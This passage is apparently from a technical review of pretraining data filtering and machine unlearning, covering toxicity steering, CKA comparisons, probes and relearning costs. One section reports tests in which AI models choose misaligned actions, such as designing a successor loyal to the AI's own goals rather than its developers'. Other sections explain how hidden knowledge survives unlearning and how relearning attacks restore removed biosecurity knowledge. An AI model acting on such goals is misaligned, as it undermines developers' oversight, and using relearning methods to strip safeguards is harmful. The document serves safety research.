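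They fitted a linear probe to the output of every attention head, using 8,960 short texts that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18) in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none, which is a small difference for such a large change in the data. The interval describes variation between heads, so it gives little indication of how much two training runs on the same data would differ. The model with 4chan text also had more heads with very high accuracy.

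Li and colleagues expected a second benefit, less overlap between toxicity and other features. A model has more features to represent than its activations have coordinates, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. With a direction v of length 1 for each feature, they define

entanglement of feature i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Suppose toxicity points along (1, 0) and anger along (0.8, 0.6), with a dot product of 0.8. Subtracting 2 units of toxicity from an activation also removes 1.6 units of anger, which a novelist using the model might want to keep. If anger pointed along (0.2, 0.98), the same correction would remove only 0.4 units. In tiny networks trained on artificial sequences, Li and colleagues found that a rare feature became less entangled as they added more examples of it. They didn't measure entanglement directly in the 1-billion-parameter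 models.

They then corrected the larger models by steering, which shifts the activations of 30 selected heads away from toxicity while the model writes. They used two sets of 3,000 prompts each, ToxiGen, about demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts, with unfinished texts that tend to draw toxic continuations. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the loss on ordinary web text:

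| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and it had a lower loss.

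The advantage is less consistent when steering is stronger. The 4chan model with medium steering had a similar loss to the clean model with strong steering, and it was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues had fitted their probes to ToxiGen texts, which may have helped on that test. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. Lower entanglement should have reduced such side effects, although the same setting may not shift both models' activations equally far.

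Other corrections gave mixed results. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the clean model scored 29.7. After ordinary fine-tuning, the scores were 25.8 and 28.0. With steering, toxicity began to rise again once the share of 4chan text passed 10%.

The models with 4chan text also trained on more text in total. A control model trained on the same amount of extra text from a politer forum would show whether the toxicity itself helped.

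*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern by removing text. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals. Afterwards, the model pretrained only on the safest documents complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model pretrained on the full corpus.

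Adding text worked better. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful passages as explanations suitable for a classroom, which lowered compliance to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why the behaviour was harmful lowered it to 20.0%. These additions taught the desired behaviour directly, so the improvement doesn't show that the original harmful text was useful.

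### Filtering out text about misbehaving AI

Some researchers worry that AI models learn to misbehave from stories and articles about AI misbehaving. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on the ordinary corpus and another on a version with most text about AI removed. For the other two, they added about 1% machine-written documents to the ordinary corpus, showing AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

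The tests describe a situation and offer two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers had written documents to match 2,671 of these questions and kept another 1,503 separate, with no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action:

| Pretraining data | Matched questions | Separate questions | Matched questions after chat training |
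|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column shows results after all four models received the same chat and safety training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points before this training but only 6 after it. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, and also filtering the corpus helped little more.

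The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour ended up behaving better than the filtered one. This resembles Li and colleagues' result, but the improvement depended on timing. When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the model still chose the bad action about 42% of the time after chat training, more often than the model trained on the ordinary corpus.

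The filtered model's 31% is below the 50% that guessing would give. The model had read little about AI, but it had presumably read plenty about people who lied or seized power, and could apply what it had learned to an AI. A filter for text about AI leaves the concept of deception in the data. The filter also removed technical articles on machine learning, not just the stories, so the experiment can't separate the effect of negative portrayals from that of reading about AI at all.

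Some of the 14-point gap may come from the question format. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for whichever answer came first, and because the researchers presented every question in both orders, this preference pulls the score towards 50%. They also trained each model only once. The effect of adding good examples is too large for these problems to explain, though it may not extend far beyond such questions. All four models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

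### Removing behaviours from fine-tuning data

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee tried to remove tendencies by filtering fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data. They fine-tuned a pretrained version of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on about 25,000 example answers. They chose seven behaviours that became more common after fine-tuning, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

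They scored every example by how much it seemed to contribute to each behaviour. They tried several scoring methods, including a linear probe, a language model as a judge, and gradient-based estimates. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, repeated the fine-tuning, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random.

For most behaviours, targeted removal did no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet the model used such phrases just as often after the researchers removed the 10% of examples rated most responsible for them. Deleting every bold marker from the data didn't reduce bold formatting either. The exception was refusal, which filtering did reduce.

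The scoring methods can work when the source of a behaviour is distinct. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. Removing the half that the judge rated worst reduced this to zero, while removing a random half reduced it only to 13.94%.

They offer two explanations for the failures. Each behaviour's influence may be spread so thinly over the examples that no small group matters much. Or the model may already have learned the behaviours as parts of an assistant character, so any fine-tuning that makes it act as an assistant brings them out together.

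Most of their evidence favours the assistant character as the explanation. Fine-tuning on programming problems alone brought out most of the behaviours, but not refusal. OLMo 3's late pretraining data had also included assistant-style answers. Starting the original model's reasoning with "Okay," was enough to produce several of the behaviours about as often as fine-tuning did. Filtering worked somewhat better when the researchers started from an earlier version of the model that hadn't yet been trained on the late pretraining data.

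Telling users that their feelings are valid fits less well. Rosser and Lee's tests suggest that the model learned this mostly during fine-tuning, but filtering still failed to remove it. The influence on this behavior may be spread over many examples. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) similarly reports that removing the harmful actions from records of AI agents at work didn't remove the misalignment that models learned from those records. The paper suggests that models may learn the tendency from the choice of words or the order of steps, but it doesn't show that they learn it from either.

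Filtering fine-tuning data sometimes helps. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts which examples will cause misalignment and removes them. In an automated audit of GPT-4.1, fine-tuning raised the misalignment score by 0.09 with this filter and by 0.13 without it. Fine-tuning on a random half of the examples raised the score by 0.21, so the amount or mixture of data can affect the score more than the filter does.

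Whether filtering pretraining data could work depends on which of Rosser and Lee's explanations is right. If the model learned the behaviours before fine-tuning, Rosser and Lee filtered the wrong data, and an earlier filter might have worked. If nearly all the data influences the behaviours, they will be hard to filter out at any stage.

### Do facts and tendencies really differ?

Without any later correction, filtering reduces both factual knowledge and tendencies such as toxicity. It brought medical exam scores down to about chance, halved toxic writing and cut bad choices about AI by roughly a third. These figures are hard to compare because a test of toxic writing has no equivalent of the chance score that marks complete ignorance on an exam.

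The probe results also look similar. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still separate medical from other text nearly as well as the baseline, and Li and colleagues' probes scored only about a point lower when 4chan was left out of the training data. Neither result shows that filtering removed the broad category from the activations.

Facts and tendencies such as toxicity differ most clearly in how filtering affects later attempts to correct the model, though the results on facts are mixed. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical words made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, while removing whole medical documents made it harder.

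O'Brien and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by testing Maini and colleagues' models as well as their own. Filtering out harmful text didn't consistently make Maini and colleagues' models more resistant to further training towards harmful behaviour, whereas filtering out biology made O'Brien and colleagues' models more resistant to relearning it. But O'Brien and colleagues' models were four times as large and were trained on a different corpus with a different kind of filter. It is plausible that tendencies survive filtering better than facts, but these studies differ in too many ways to establish that.

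A fairer test would train two models of the same design on the same corpus, with medical text removed for one and an equal amount of toxic text removed for the other, then give both the same later training. It should also include a tendency with its own vocabulary, such as using racial slurs, and knowledge without one, such as how to manipulate people, which a model could pick up from ordinary novels. If the slurs were easier to filter out, the important difference would be how widely the evidence is spread through the corpus, not whether it teaches a fact or a tendency.

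## Do unlearned models resemble filtered models inside?

If a model has already been trained on unfiltered data, the developer has to retrain it to apply filtering. Unlearning is meant to give much the same result with far less compute. Most tests of unlearning measure the model's outputs, but an unlearned model can answer like a filtered one and still differ from it internally.

### Gradient ascent and RMU

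Ordinary training lowers the loss by moving the weights θ a small step η against the gradient. Gradient ascent reverses the sign for the forget data F:

training: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

gradient ascent: θ ← θ + η · ∇L_F(θ)

Each step makes the model worse at predicting the forget data, and nothing in the formula tells it when to stop. The loss −ln p has no upper limit, and the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it gets stronger as the model gets worse. Left running, gradient ascent can ruin the whole model. Developers therefore usually add a term for the retain data R and minimise

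−L_F(θ) + α · L_R(θ)

where α sets how much the retain data count.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) comes from the makers of the WMDP questions and works on activations instead of outputs. Let h(x) be the model's activation for a token at one chosen layer, and h₀(x) the activation at the same layer in a frozen copy of the original model. Let u be a random vector of length 1 and c a fixed number. RMU minimises

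average over F of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · average over R of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Suppose c·u is (6, 8). A virology token at (1, 2) contributes 5² + 6² = 61 to the virology average, and the loss falls as the activation moves towards (6, 8). A cooking token that drifts from (3, 1) to (3, 1.5) contributes 0.5² = 0.25, multiplied by α. After enough training, the later layers get nearly the same input for all virology text, so they can extract little information from it.

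Neither formula refers to a filtered model, so any resemblance between an unlearned model and a filtered one is a side effect. A filtered model processes virology text using whatever it learned from other subjects, and nothing in its training should push all of that text to one random point. Gradient ascent can also raise the loss on virology text far above that of a model that has never read any.

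### The retrained reference

Comparing an unlearned model with the original shows how much it changed, but not whether it changed in the right way, since scrambling the weights would also change it a lot. Researchers therefore use a model retrained without F as the standard, because it shows what training would have produced if F had never been in the data. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, defines exact unlearning as retraining from scratch on the retain data, and says this takes too much compute to be practical.

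The retrained reference is a model trained on perfectly filtered data, at least by the researchers' definition of F. The comparison needs more than one such model, because training runs on the same data produce different networks if the random starting weights or the order of the examples differ. An unlearned model should differ from the retrained models no more than they differ from each other.

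Retraining ten models is practical for small image classifiers. The ten in *Erased, but Not Gone* took 59 minutes in total on one A100 processor. Ten training runs like those O'Brien and colleagues used for their filtered language models would take about fifty days on 128 newer processors.

### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers can't compare two networks coordinate by coordinate, because the seventh coordinate in one may do the work of the three-hundredth in the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two networks arrange the same inputs relative to each other:

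1. Run the same inputs through both networks and put the activations into two tables, X and Y, with one row per input.
2. Subtract each column's average from that column.
3. Calculate K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry K_ij is the dot product of the first network's activations for inputs i and j, which is large and positive if they point the same way.
4. Compare the two sets of dot products:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

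Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 if two sets of activations are arranged the same way and 0 if their arrangements are unrelated. *POUR* (2025), which proposes unlearning methods for image models, uses CKA because rotating or rescaling the activations doesn't change the score.

Take four pictures: a plane by day, a plane at night, a bird by day and a bird at night. Network A has one coordinate, with values 1, 1, −1 and −1, so it separates planes from birds. Here is its CKA with three other made-up networks:

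| Activations for the four pictures | What the network separates | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, 2, 2 | Planes from birds | 1 |
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | Planes from birds and day from night | 0.71 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | Day from night | 0 |

CKA can miss weak features. If the day-and-night coordinates in the second row were 0.3 and −0.3, the CKA would be 0.996, yet a linear probe could still separate day from night perfectly. CKA also misses any shift that all the inputs share, because of the subtraction in step 2. If researchers calculate CKA on pictures of planes alone, it compares how the networks arrange those pictures, but not how well they separate planes from birds.

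A model's behaviour can therefore change a great deal while the CKA between its old and new activations stays high. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) reports that unlearning with harmful text cut the success rate of harmful image prompts against the model LLaVA from 86% to 1%. The CKA between its activations for harmful images before and after unlearning was 0.95.

### Seven methods and ten retrained classifiers

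*Erased, but Not Gone*, from June 2026, tests seven unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes of equal size. The main experiment made an image classifier forget the airplane class. The researchers used CKA at the last layer before the output to compare each unlearned classifier with ten classifiers retrained without that class. They used an eleventh retrained classifier as a control.

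| Classifier | Accuracy on the forgotten class | CKA with the retrained models, forgotten class | Probe accuracy on the forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained (control) | 0% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 83.4% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 74.7% |

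The other two methods, Boundary Shrink and UNSIR, damaged the classifier's accuracy on the remaining nine classes. The five unlearned classifiers in the table kept at least 96.9% accuracy on those classes, so they look successful when judged only by their outputs.

Unlearned models do not resemble filtered models internally, as measured by CKA. Pairs of retrained classifiers scored 0.78 to 0.84, while no unlearned classifier scored above 0.63 against the retrained ones. The original classifier scored 0.58 before any unlearning, so the best method closed less than a quarter of the gap. SCRUB and Amnesiac left the classifier less similar to the retrained ones than it was originally.

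Some of the mismatch was in the classes the classifier was meant to keep. The researchers calculated how each method shifted the average activation and compared the direction of that shift with the one from retraining. For airplanes, SCRUB shifted the average in nearly the same direction as retraining (a cosine similarity of 0.925). For the nine classes it was meant to keep, the similarity was −0.280, so SCRUB shifted the average partly the opposite way. The retrained control scored 0.956 for airplanes and 0.543 for the other nine classes.

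The classifiers started from weights already trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, so they were less independent than "from scratch" suggests. This may have made the retrained classifiers more alike, and so made the standard stricter. But it can't fully explain the low forget-set CKA, which was also well below the retrained reference on CIFAR-100 itself, where training began without such weights. That test used only one retrained model, though.

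Other image studies partly agree. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) reports that existing methods, tested on the much larger ImageNet collection, mainly change the last layer and keep the original model's representations. But *AI Engram* (2026) reports that its own method came closest to the retrained model by CKA on both CIFAR collections, so low similarity isn't inevitable. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) concludes that unlearning can succeed without reproducing the internal changes of retraining. Internal similarity may not matter to a company that only offers access to outputs, but anyone who releases the weights has more reason to care about it.

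### Why a class the model never saw scores 45%

For the last column of the table, the researchers froze each classifier and fitted a linear probe to its activations using labelled pictures from all ten classes. Random guessing would get 10% right. The probe on the retrained classifier recognised 45.1% of the airplanes, although that classifier had never trained on one.

The probe wasn't simply labelling everything as an airplane. It got 98.26% of the other pictures right, so at most 1.74% of them could have received that label. As there were nine times as many of them, at least 74% of the pictures that the probe called airplanes must have been airplanes:

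0.4514 / (0.4514 + 9 × 0.0174) = 0.74

The probe learned the name of the class from its labels, but the information that distinguishes airplanes had to come from the classifier's activations. A network trained on birds, ships and trucks probably computes features for wings, sky and metal surfaces, and some combination of these picks out many airplanes. The published comparison doesn't include an untrained network, which would show how much of the 45% comes from training on the other classes. The probe was also trained for only ten passes through the data at a low learning rate, so a probe trained for longer might have found more.

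For filtering, this means that zero, or even chance, is the wrong target for a probe. A perfect filter would still leave a category partly decodable, so a probe that beats chance on a filtered model is no proof that the filter missed anything. An unlearned model should be judged by how far it stays above the retrained one. POUR-P kept 72% of the original classifier's margin over the retrained control:

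(83.4 − 45.1) / (98.2 − 45.1) = 0.72

For SCRUB the figure is only 2%, even though its CKA was lower than POUR-P's. The two measures can disagree because forget-set CKA compares airplanes only with each other, while the probe separates them from the other classes. Amnesiac had rearranged the airplanes' representations almost completely, yet the probe still identified three-quarters of them.

A model can also arrange pictures of a class it never trained on in much the same way as a model that did train on it. *Erase at the Core* (2026) compared original classifiers with ones retrained without certain classes. On test pictures of those classes, CKA similarity was 0.79 in one set of experiments and 0.89 in another, so leaving the classes out of training changed how the models arranged the pictures only moderately.

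### Retraining also adds features

One might picture a filtered model as the unfiltered baseline with a piece missing. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, show that this can be wrong. In their made-up example, a model can predict the label from an easy shortcut or from a more complicated pattern. The pattern points to the right label in the 99% of examples that the developer keeps, but only with a strength of 0.01. In the 1% to be forgotten, it points to the wrong label with a strength of 0.99. Over the full data, the two cancel:

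0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

A model trained on everything learns only the shortcut, but one retrained without the 1% comes to rely on the pattern. Unlearning by deletion alone can't produce this feature, because the original model never had it. Dolgova and colleagues prove that training on random labels for the forget data, with or without further training on the retain data, leaves the shortcut too strong. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance between the shortcut and the pattern, but under some conditions it takes nearly as long as retraining.

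The example was built to show this effect, so they also looked for it in real networks. They removed 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and trained 20 copies of a small vision transformer with each procedure. A feature in their sense is a main direction of variation in the activations that responds to the pictures in a recognisable pattern. Each feature t of the retrained models has a strength w_t and a penalty d_t, from 0 if the other models have a good match for it to 1 if nothing in them resembles it:

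discrepancy = √(Σ (w_t d_t)²) / √(Σ w_t²)

If the retrained models had two features with strengths of 4 and 3 and an unlearned model lacked only the weaker one, the discrepancy would be 3/5 = 0.6. The reverse comparison finds features that the unlearned models have and the retrained ones lack.

Retraining removed some of the original models' features and added others to a similar extent. On the forgotten classes, none of the eight unlearning methods produced features close to those of the retrained models. Some methods left the features close to the original models', while others moved them far away without bringing them closer to the retrained models'. Using CKA to compare only with the original models would not distinguish this second group from successful unlearning.

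Missing features also hurt harmless abilities in some unlearned networks. Dolgova and colleagues froze each network and trained a new output layer on it to identify flowers. The networks retrained without the data got 90.3% right and the originals 89.7%, but networks unlearned with random labels got 75.5%. For one of the unlearning methods, SalUn, restoring the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not.

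### Hidden knowledge in small networks

In very small networks, researchers can read knowledge directly from the weights. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on logical formulas such as "(A and B) or (C and D)", where each bracket stands for a concept. A neuron's weights show which brackets it detects. The researchers then made the networks forget one bracket, using settings chosen to keep the others.

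After gradient ascent, the cosine distance between the old and new weight patterns was 0.000 for neurons that detect brackets and 0.002 for neurons that suppress false alarms. A distance of 0 means the patterns are the same, and 1 means they are unrelated. Cosine distance ignores size, so halving every weight would also give a distance of 0. Gradient ascent appears to have weakened the concept without dismantling the structure that detects it.

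A new network trained to imitate the old one only on the other brackets had distances of about 1. But if such a network starts from random weights, its neurons end up in a different order, so its distances would probably be about 1 even if it had learned every bracket. Kodama and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a retrained network, which would have shown whether this is true.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* adds a reason why outputs change first. The researchers deleted half of their artificial language's grammar rules from the later training data, and the models soon stopped using those rules. But for many times more training steps, the models still treated a phrase built with a deleted rule as equivalent to one built with a kept rule, and could use it to predict what came next.

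Changing the learning rate, η, distinguished the two processes. If every step pushes a weight the same way, the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel and it moves only about η√t. Halving η should therefore double the time a change takes under a steady push and quadruple it under random drift. The time the models took to stop using the rules varied with η as expected for a steady push, while the time they took to lose the representations varied as expected for random drift. The new data seem to have put no steady pressure on the models to remove the old representations, which decayed through accumulated noise.

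A model trained on English and French and then on English alone behaved similarly. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after that. Two larger models for writing code showed the same separation between behavior and representations only in some cases. All these experiments used ordinary further training, without gradient ascent or RMU. None included a comparison with a model trained on the reduced data from the start, which would have had no chance to learn the deleted rules.

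### How much of this applies to language models?

The basic argument in *Erased, but Not Gone* carries over to language models, but its proof may not. The paper proves that two classifiers can give identical outputs with different activations. Their outputs stay the same if the activations for forgotten pictures differ by any vector z that the output weights W turn into zero (Wz = 0). An image classifier with 512 coordinates and ten outputs has at least 502 independent directions like this. A language model such as Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates and 32,000 possible tokens, so it may have none.

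*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a weaker condition. Adding the same amount to every token score leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so a direction in the model's representations that adds almost the same amount to every score barely affects the output, however much information it carries. The proof shows that a language model can hide knowledge in this way, but it doesn't show that any real model does.

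Their experiments suggest that real unlearned models do retain some of the knowledge they appear to have lost. They trained a new output layer at every layer of several unlearned language models, using 80% of the questions about the material to be forgotten, and tested it on the rest. One question was about the year in which a television presenter had hosted a party. A model that had unlearned the news articles answered 2004, but the new output layer at an intermediate layer gave the correct year, 2005.

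RMU lowered the model's score on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions to 31.2%, compared with 41.6% and 42.5% for two other methods. Earlier linear probes had also found little of this knowledge in the RMU model. Yet Reisizadeh and colleagues' probe, which writes whole answers, recovered more of it from the RMU model than from the others. RMU pulls the activations towards one point without making them identical, and a trained output layer may magnify the small differences that remain.

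Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, found something similar for skills. They trained Llama 2 7B on random answers to 21 kinds of two-choice question. Afterwards, linear probes could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, even on tasks where the model's accuracy had fallen to chance.

Neither study compares these probe scores with those of a retrained model, so some of what the probes recovered may be guesswork. Kim and colleagues found on TOFU that even a language model that never saw the forget set gives some matching answers. The 45% for airplanes shows how large the guessed share can be inside a model.

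*Hubble* (2025) compares unlearned models with models that never saw the unwanted texts, but only by their outputs. It trained pairs of language models that differ only in whether certain texts were added to the pretraining data, then applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to the largest model that had seen the texts, which had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. No method made this model match its counterpart on the forget set while preserving its other abilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that even models trained to match the outputs of a reference model without the unwanted ability kept hidden traces of it, but that new models trained on their outputs did not.

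No published study seems to have measured CKA between an unlearned language model and one retrained without the pretraining data that the first unlearned. The image results are a reason to expect a mismatch in language models too, but not necessarily one of the same size. The image classifiers only had to separate ten classes, whereas a language model has to predict every detail of its text. A language model may therefore learn more about a missing subject from the remaining text, which would make the original, filtered and unlearned models more similar internally.

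Researchers could run a first test with the models O'Brien and colleagues released, by applying RMU to the unfiltered baseline and measuring whether its activations for virology text become more like those of the filtered models. They would also need at least two filtered models that differ only in their random starting point, to know how much similarity to expect.

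## How much training brings the removed knowledge back?

The amount of training needed to bring knowledge back can help determine whether a model lacks it or has it but doesn't show it. If the weights still encode the knowledge and later training has only kept it out of the model's output, a little more training should restore it. If the knowledge is absent, training should take much longer because the model has to learn each fact from text that contains it.

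The clearest sign of hidden knowledge is a fact that returns without anyone teaching it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) divided facts that Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had unlearned into groups, so that learning some of them would not help the model guess the others. They then retrained the model on most of the groups and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the remaining facts returned to at least 88% of the original model's for all three unlearning methods they tested, including RMU, which pushes the activations for forget-domain text towards one random point. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing. If the original model had scored 70% on four-option questions, 88% of its score would be about 62%, or 81% of its margin over chance.

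In a related test, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on general text unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking soon stopped working under this training, but the filtered models scored no better on biosecurity questions than before. Because general text may uncover hidden biology knowledge but can hardly teach it, this is good evidence that the filtered models had little hidden biology knowledge.

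### What else changes the speed of relearning

When the training text covers the forget domain, the model may be learning the subject as well as recovering it. Deeb and Roger point out that researchers then lack a reliable baseline. If a model regains its score after 500 steps, researchers can't tell from that number alone whether the knowledge was hidden or new. Some safeguards also aim to slow further training, which can make knowledge look absent when it isn't.

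In small experiments, a reference model retrained without the forget set can supply the missing baseline. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) takes such a model and several unlearned models, trains them all on a small part of the forget set, and compares them. The reference model remained poor at completing the answers throughout. Models unlearned with RMU regained this ability, though less sharply when the paper's own version of RMU was used. The model unlearned with the paper's version of another method stayed close to the reference, so unlearned knowledge doesn't always return quickly.

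General skill can speed up relearning even when the specific knowledge is absent. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, measured this with a very small language model and a classification task:

| Model before relearning | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, never taught the task | 75 |
| Taught the task, then unlearned it | 252 |
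| Random weights | More than 1,000 |

The never-taught model and the random network both lacked the skill, but the never-taught model learned it at least 13 times faster because it already knew something about language. The unlearned model took more than three times as long as the model that had never learned the task. Its slowness can't mean that it had less of the skill than a model with none, so the unlearning must have made the task harder to learn. (The never-taught model was also worse at the abilities the researchers wanted to keep, so the two differed in more than their history.)

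*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that a rise in accuracy is hard to interpret when models start from different accuracies. If one model rises from 25% to 45% and another from 35% to 47%, the second gains less but ends with higher accuracy. The paper therefore also compares models that have nearly the same accuracy before relearning.

### From 100,000 tokens to 300 million

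Published figures for how much training restores the removed knowledge in filtered models vary widely. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted relearning, as measured by biosecurity questions, through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. That was more than ten times as much training as the post-training safeguards withstood. They still describe it as not very large in absolute terms, because someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They also caution that other training methods might restore the knowledge sooner. Any measured amount of training is therefore only the lowest that researchers have found so far.

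Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text their models had to train on to match the unfiltered baseline's loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masked model 3 times as many and the token-removal model 13 times as many. Before this training, the RMU model had the highest loss, which Rathi and Radford give as 10.73. That is about three times the token-removal model's loss and close to the 11.5 expected from guessing uniformly among the roughly 100,000 possible tokens. But the RMU model's loss fell steeply within a few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually.

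Shilov and colleagues trained their Wikipedia models further on biology. To match the baseline's loss on biology, the RMU model needed 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the strictly filtered and gradient-masked models 92 million each. The masked model was also somewhat worse in general. To test whether this alone explained its slow relearning, they compared it with filtered models stopped early, at the same level of general performance. In the later part of relearning, the masked model improved no more slowly than the weakly filtered one, so its slightly higher token count is weak evidence that masking removed more biology.

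The lowest counts come from *DETER*, which tests a method that adds suppression to filtering. The model pretrains on a corpus without the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary steps, the program takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. This adds about 2% to the compute. At about 1 billion parameters, the models needed the following amounts of medical text to match the unfiltered baseline's loss on medical papers:

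| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million |

### Why the counts differ so much

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood training on about 3,000 times as much text as the document-filtered model in *DETER* needed to catch up. The main reason is probably that O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with biosecurity questions, while *DETER* measured loss on medical papers. A model can lower its loss on medical papers a good deal by learning how they are written, for example that "statistically" often comes before "significant". To answer a biosecurity question, it often needs a fact that may appear in only a few papers.

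Some baselines are also easier to match than others. *DETER*'s baseline learned medicine from educational web pages but was tested on research papers. The filtered model then trained on research papers, which gave it an advantage in style and vocabulary. It matched the baseline's loss after 0.10 million tokens, about the length of one book. The filter had removed about 4 billion tokens, and one book can't replace all the medicine in them, so matching the loss doesn't mean that the model had recovered the baseline's medical knowledge.

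In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the baseline had trained on the same kind of text as the test. Biology made up 3.7% of its 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Relearning therefore took this share of the biology that the baseline had seen:

weak filter: 85 / 137 = 62%

RMU: 13 / 137 = 9%

These figures are much closer to what we would expect if the filtered models had to relearn most of the subject and the RMU model didn't. This comparison is more useful than the raw counts for judging whether the knowledge is absent, though it comes from small models and measures only loss.

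O'Brien and colleagues' baseline was also harder to match because it trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in *DETER*, and so had more chance to learn rare facts.

Rathi and Radford used RMU as an alternative to filtering, on a model that had learned medicine, while *DETER* applies it to a model that had already missed most of the medical text. This explains how relearning medicine can take less text after RMU than after document filtering in one study and more in the other. The studies also disagree about token filtering. By Rathi and Radford's figures, relearning took about nine times as much text after token removal as after document filtering, but in *DETER* it took only about twice as much. The models differ in size, classifier and pretraining method, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

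### Does relearning cost rise or fall with scale?

Rathi and Radford report that larger models need less relearning, and that the cost falls fastest for RMU. *DETER* reports that the cost of undoing suppression rises more than fivefold between its smallest and largest models. Much of the disagreement comes from the units. Rathi and Radford divide the cost by the compute used for pretraining, while *DETER* counts tokens. Since its models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, its counts can be converted:

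| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1,030 million parameters | Per million pretraining tokens, 113 million parameters | Per million pretraining tokens, 1,030 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | 58 | 5 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million | 75 | 7 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million | 71 | 11 |
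| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | 173 | 101 |

Rathi and Radford measure relearning as a share of pretraining, and that share shrinks as models get larger for every method, including suppression. Measured in tokens, larger models need less training to relearn after document filtering, with or without RMU, but more after token filtering or suppression. The share of pretraining compares relearning with the work of building a model from scratch, while the token count measures how much text on the subject someone would have to find.

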